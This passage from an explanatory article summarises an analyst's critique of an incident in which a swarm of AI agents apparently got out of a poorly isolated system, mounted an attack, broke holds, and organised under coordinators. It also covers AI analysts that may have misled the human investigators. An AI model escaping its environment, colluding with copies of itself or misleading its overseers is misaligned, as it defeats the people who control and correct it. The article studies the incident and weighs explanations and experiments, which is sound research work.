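Similarity might also explain the sacrifices. Rao discusses the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's suggestion that the agents reasoned in line with functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were also deciding for every copy that reasons the same way. An agent following this theory could accept a loss for itself if the copies gained more in total. KAM1196A's phrase "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" fits this quite well. But Rao points out that learned teamwork, imitation of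 human roles, general helpfulness or ordinary reciprocity could produce the same behaviour. KAM1196A also appealed to fairness and its promise, so its words don't show which explanation is correct.

The agents sometimes made different decisions. Some broke holds that others respected, one declined to attack, and agent 49903 withdrew from an experiment that others carried out. Each agent had its own task, budget and history, which can lead copies of one model to decide differently.

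### How much of the hierarchy observers read into the record

Rao argues that observers of the incident are prone to "narrative overcompletion", in which they notice a real resemblance to a familiar story and then fill in details from the story that aren't in the evidence. For example, the evidence shows that an agent used its remaining computation on an experiment that could only help others. Saying that it sacrificed itself for its comrades adds loyalty and mortality. Similarly, calling an agent a "boss" adds a right to give orders and the power to dismiss people.

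He finds the same mistake in the agents, which built elaborate plans around a scorer that did not exist. He still thinks they planned for themselves and, to some degree, organised themselves, but he sees no evidence that they invented an independent final goal. His post is from a newsletter section he writes with AI assistance, so it may have similar problems.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the swarm. These AI analysts made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the swarm look more impressive and coordinated than it was, and they cannot rule out that the AI analysts deliberately misled them.

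Some findings are much more certain than others. The investigators traced 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more, so there is little doubt about who wrote what. The handover and the appeals to KAM1196A are also recorded in the agents' own words, though the investigators reconstructed one appeal from two fragments. The 10% share of assignments is less certain because it compares counts from two different methods. The claims about the agents' motives are the least certain because they rely on another model's interpretation of written reasoning that may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

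Other critics see the attack mainly as a security failure. Rao cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated system. Rao accepts that this explains how the agents got out, but says it doesn't explain why they then divided up work and followed coordinators.

He suggests separating these explanations by fixing the security problems, then giving a large population of agents difficult tasks and a safe shared message board. The experimenters could describe the other agents as copies or as rivals, or change what the agents believe about the scorer without changing the scorer. To study hierarchy, they should also vary the budgets and include a model with no training in delegation. If coordinators still emerged among agents with equal budgets and no delegation training, neither unequal budgets nor that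 training would be necessary for leadership.
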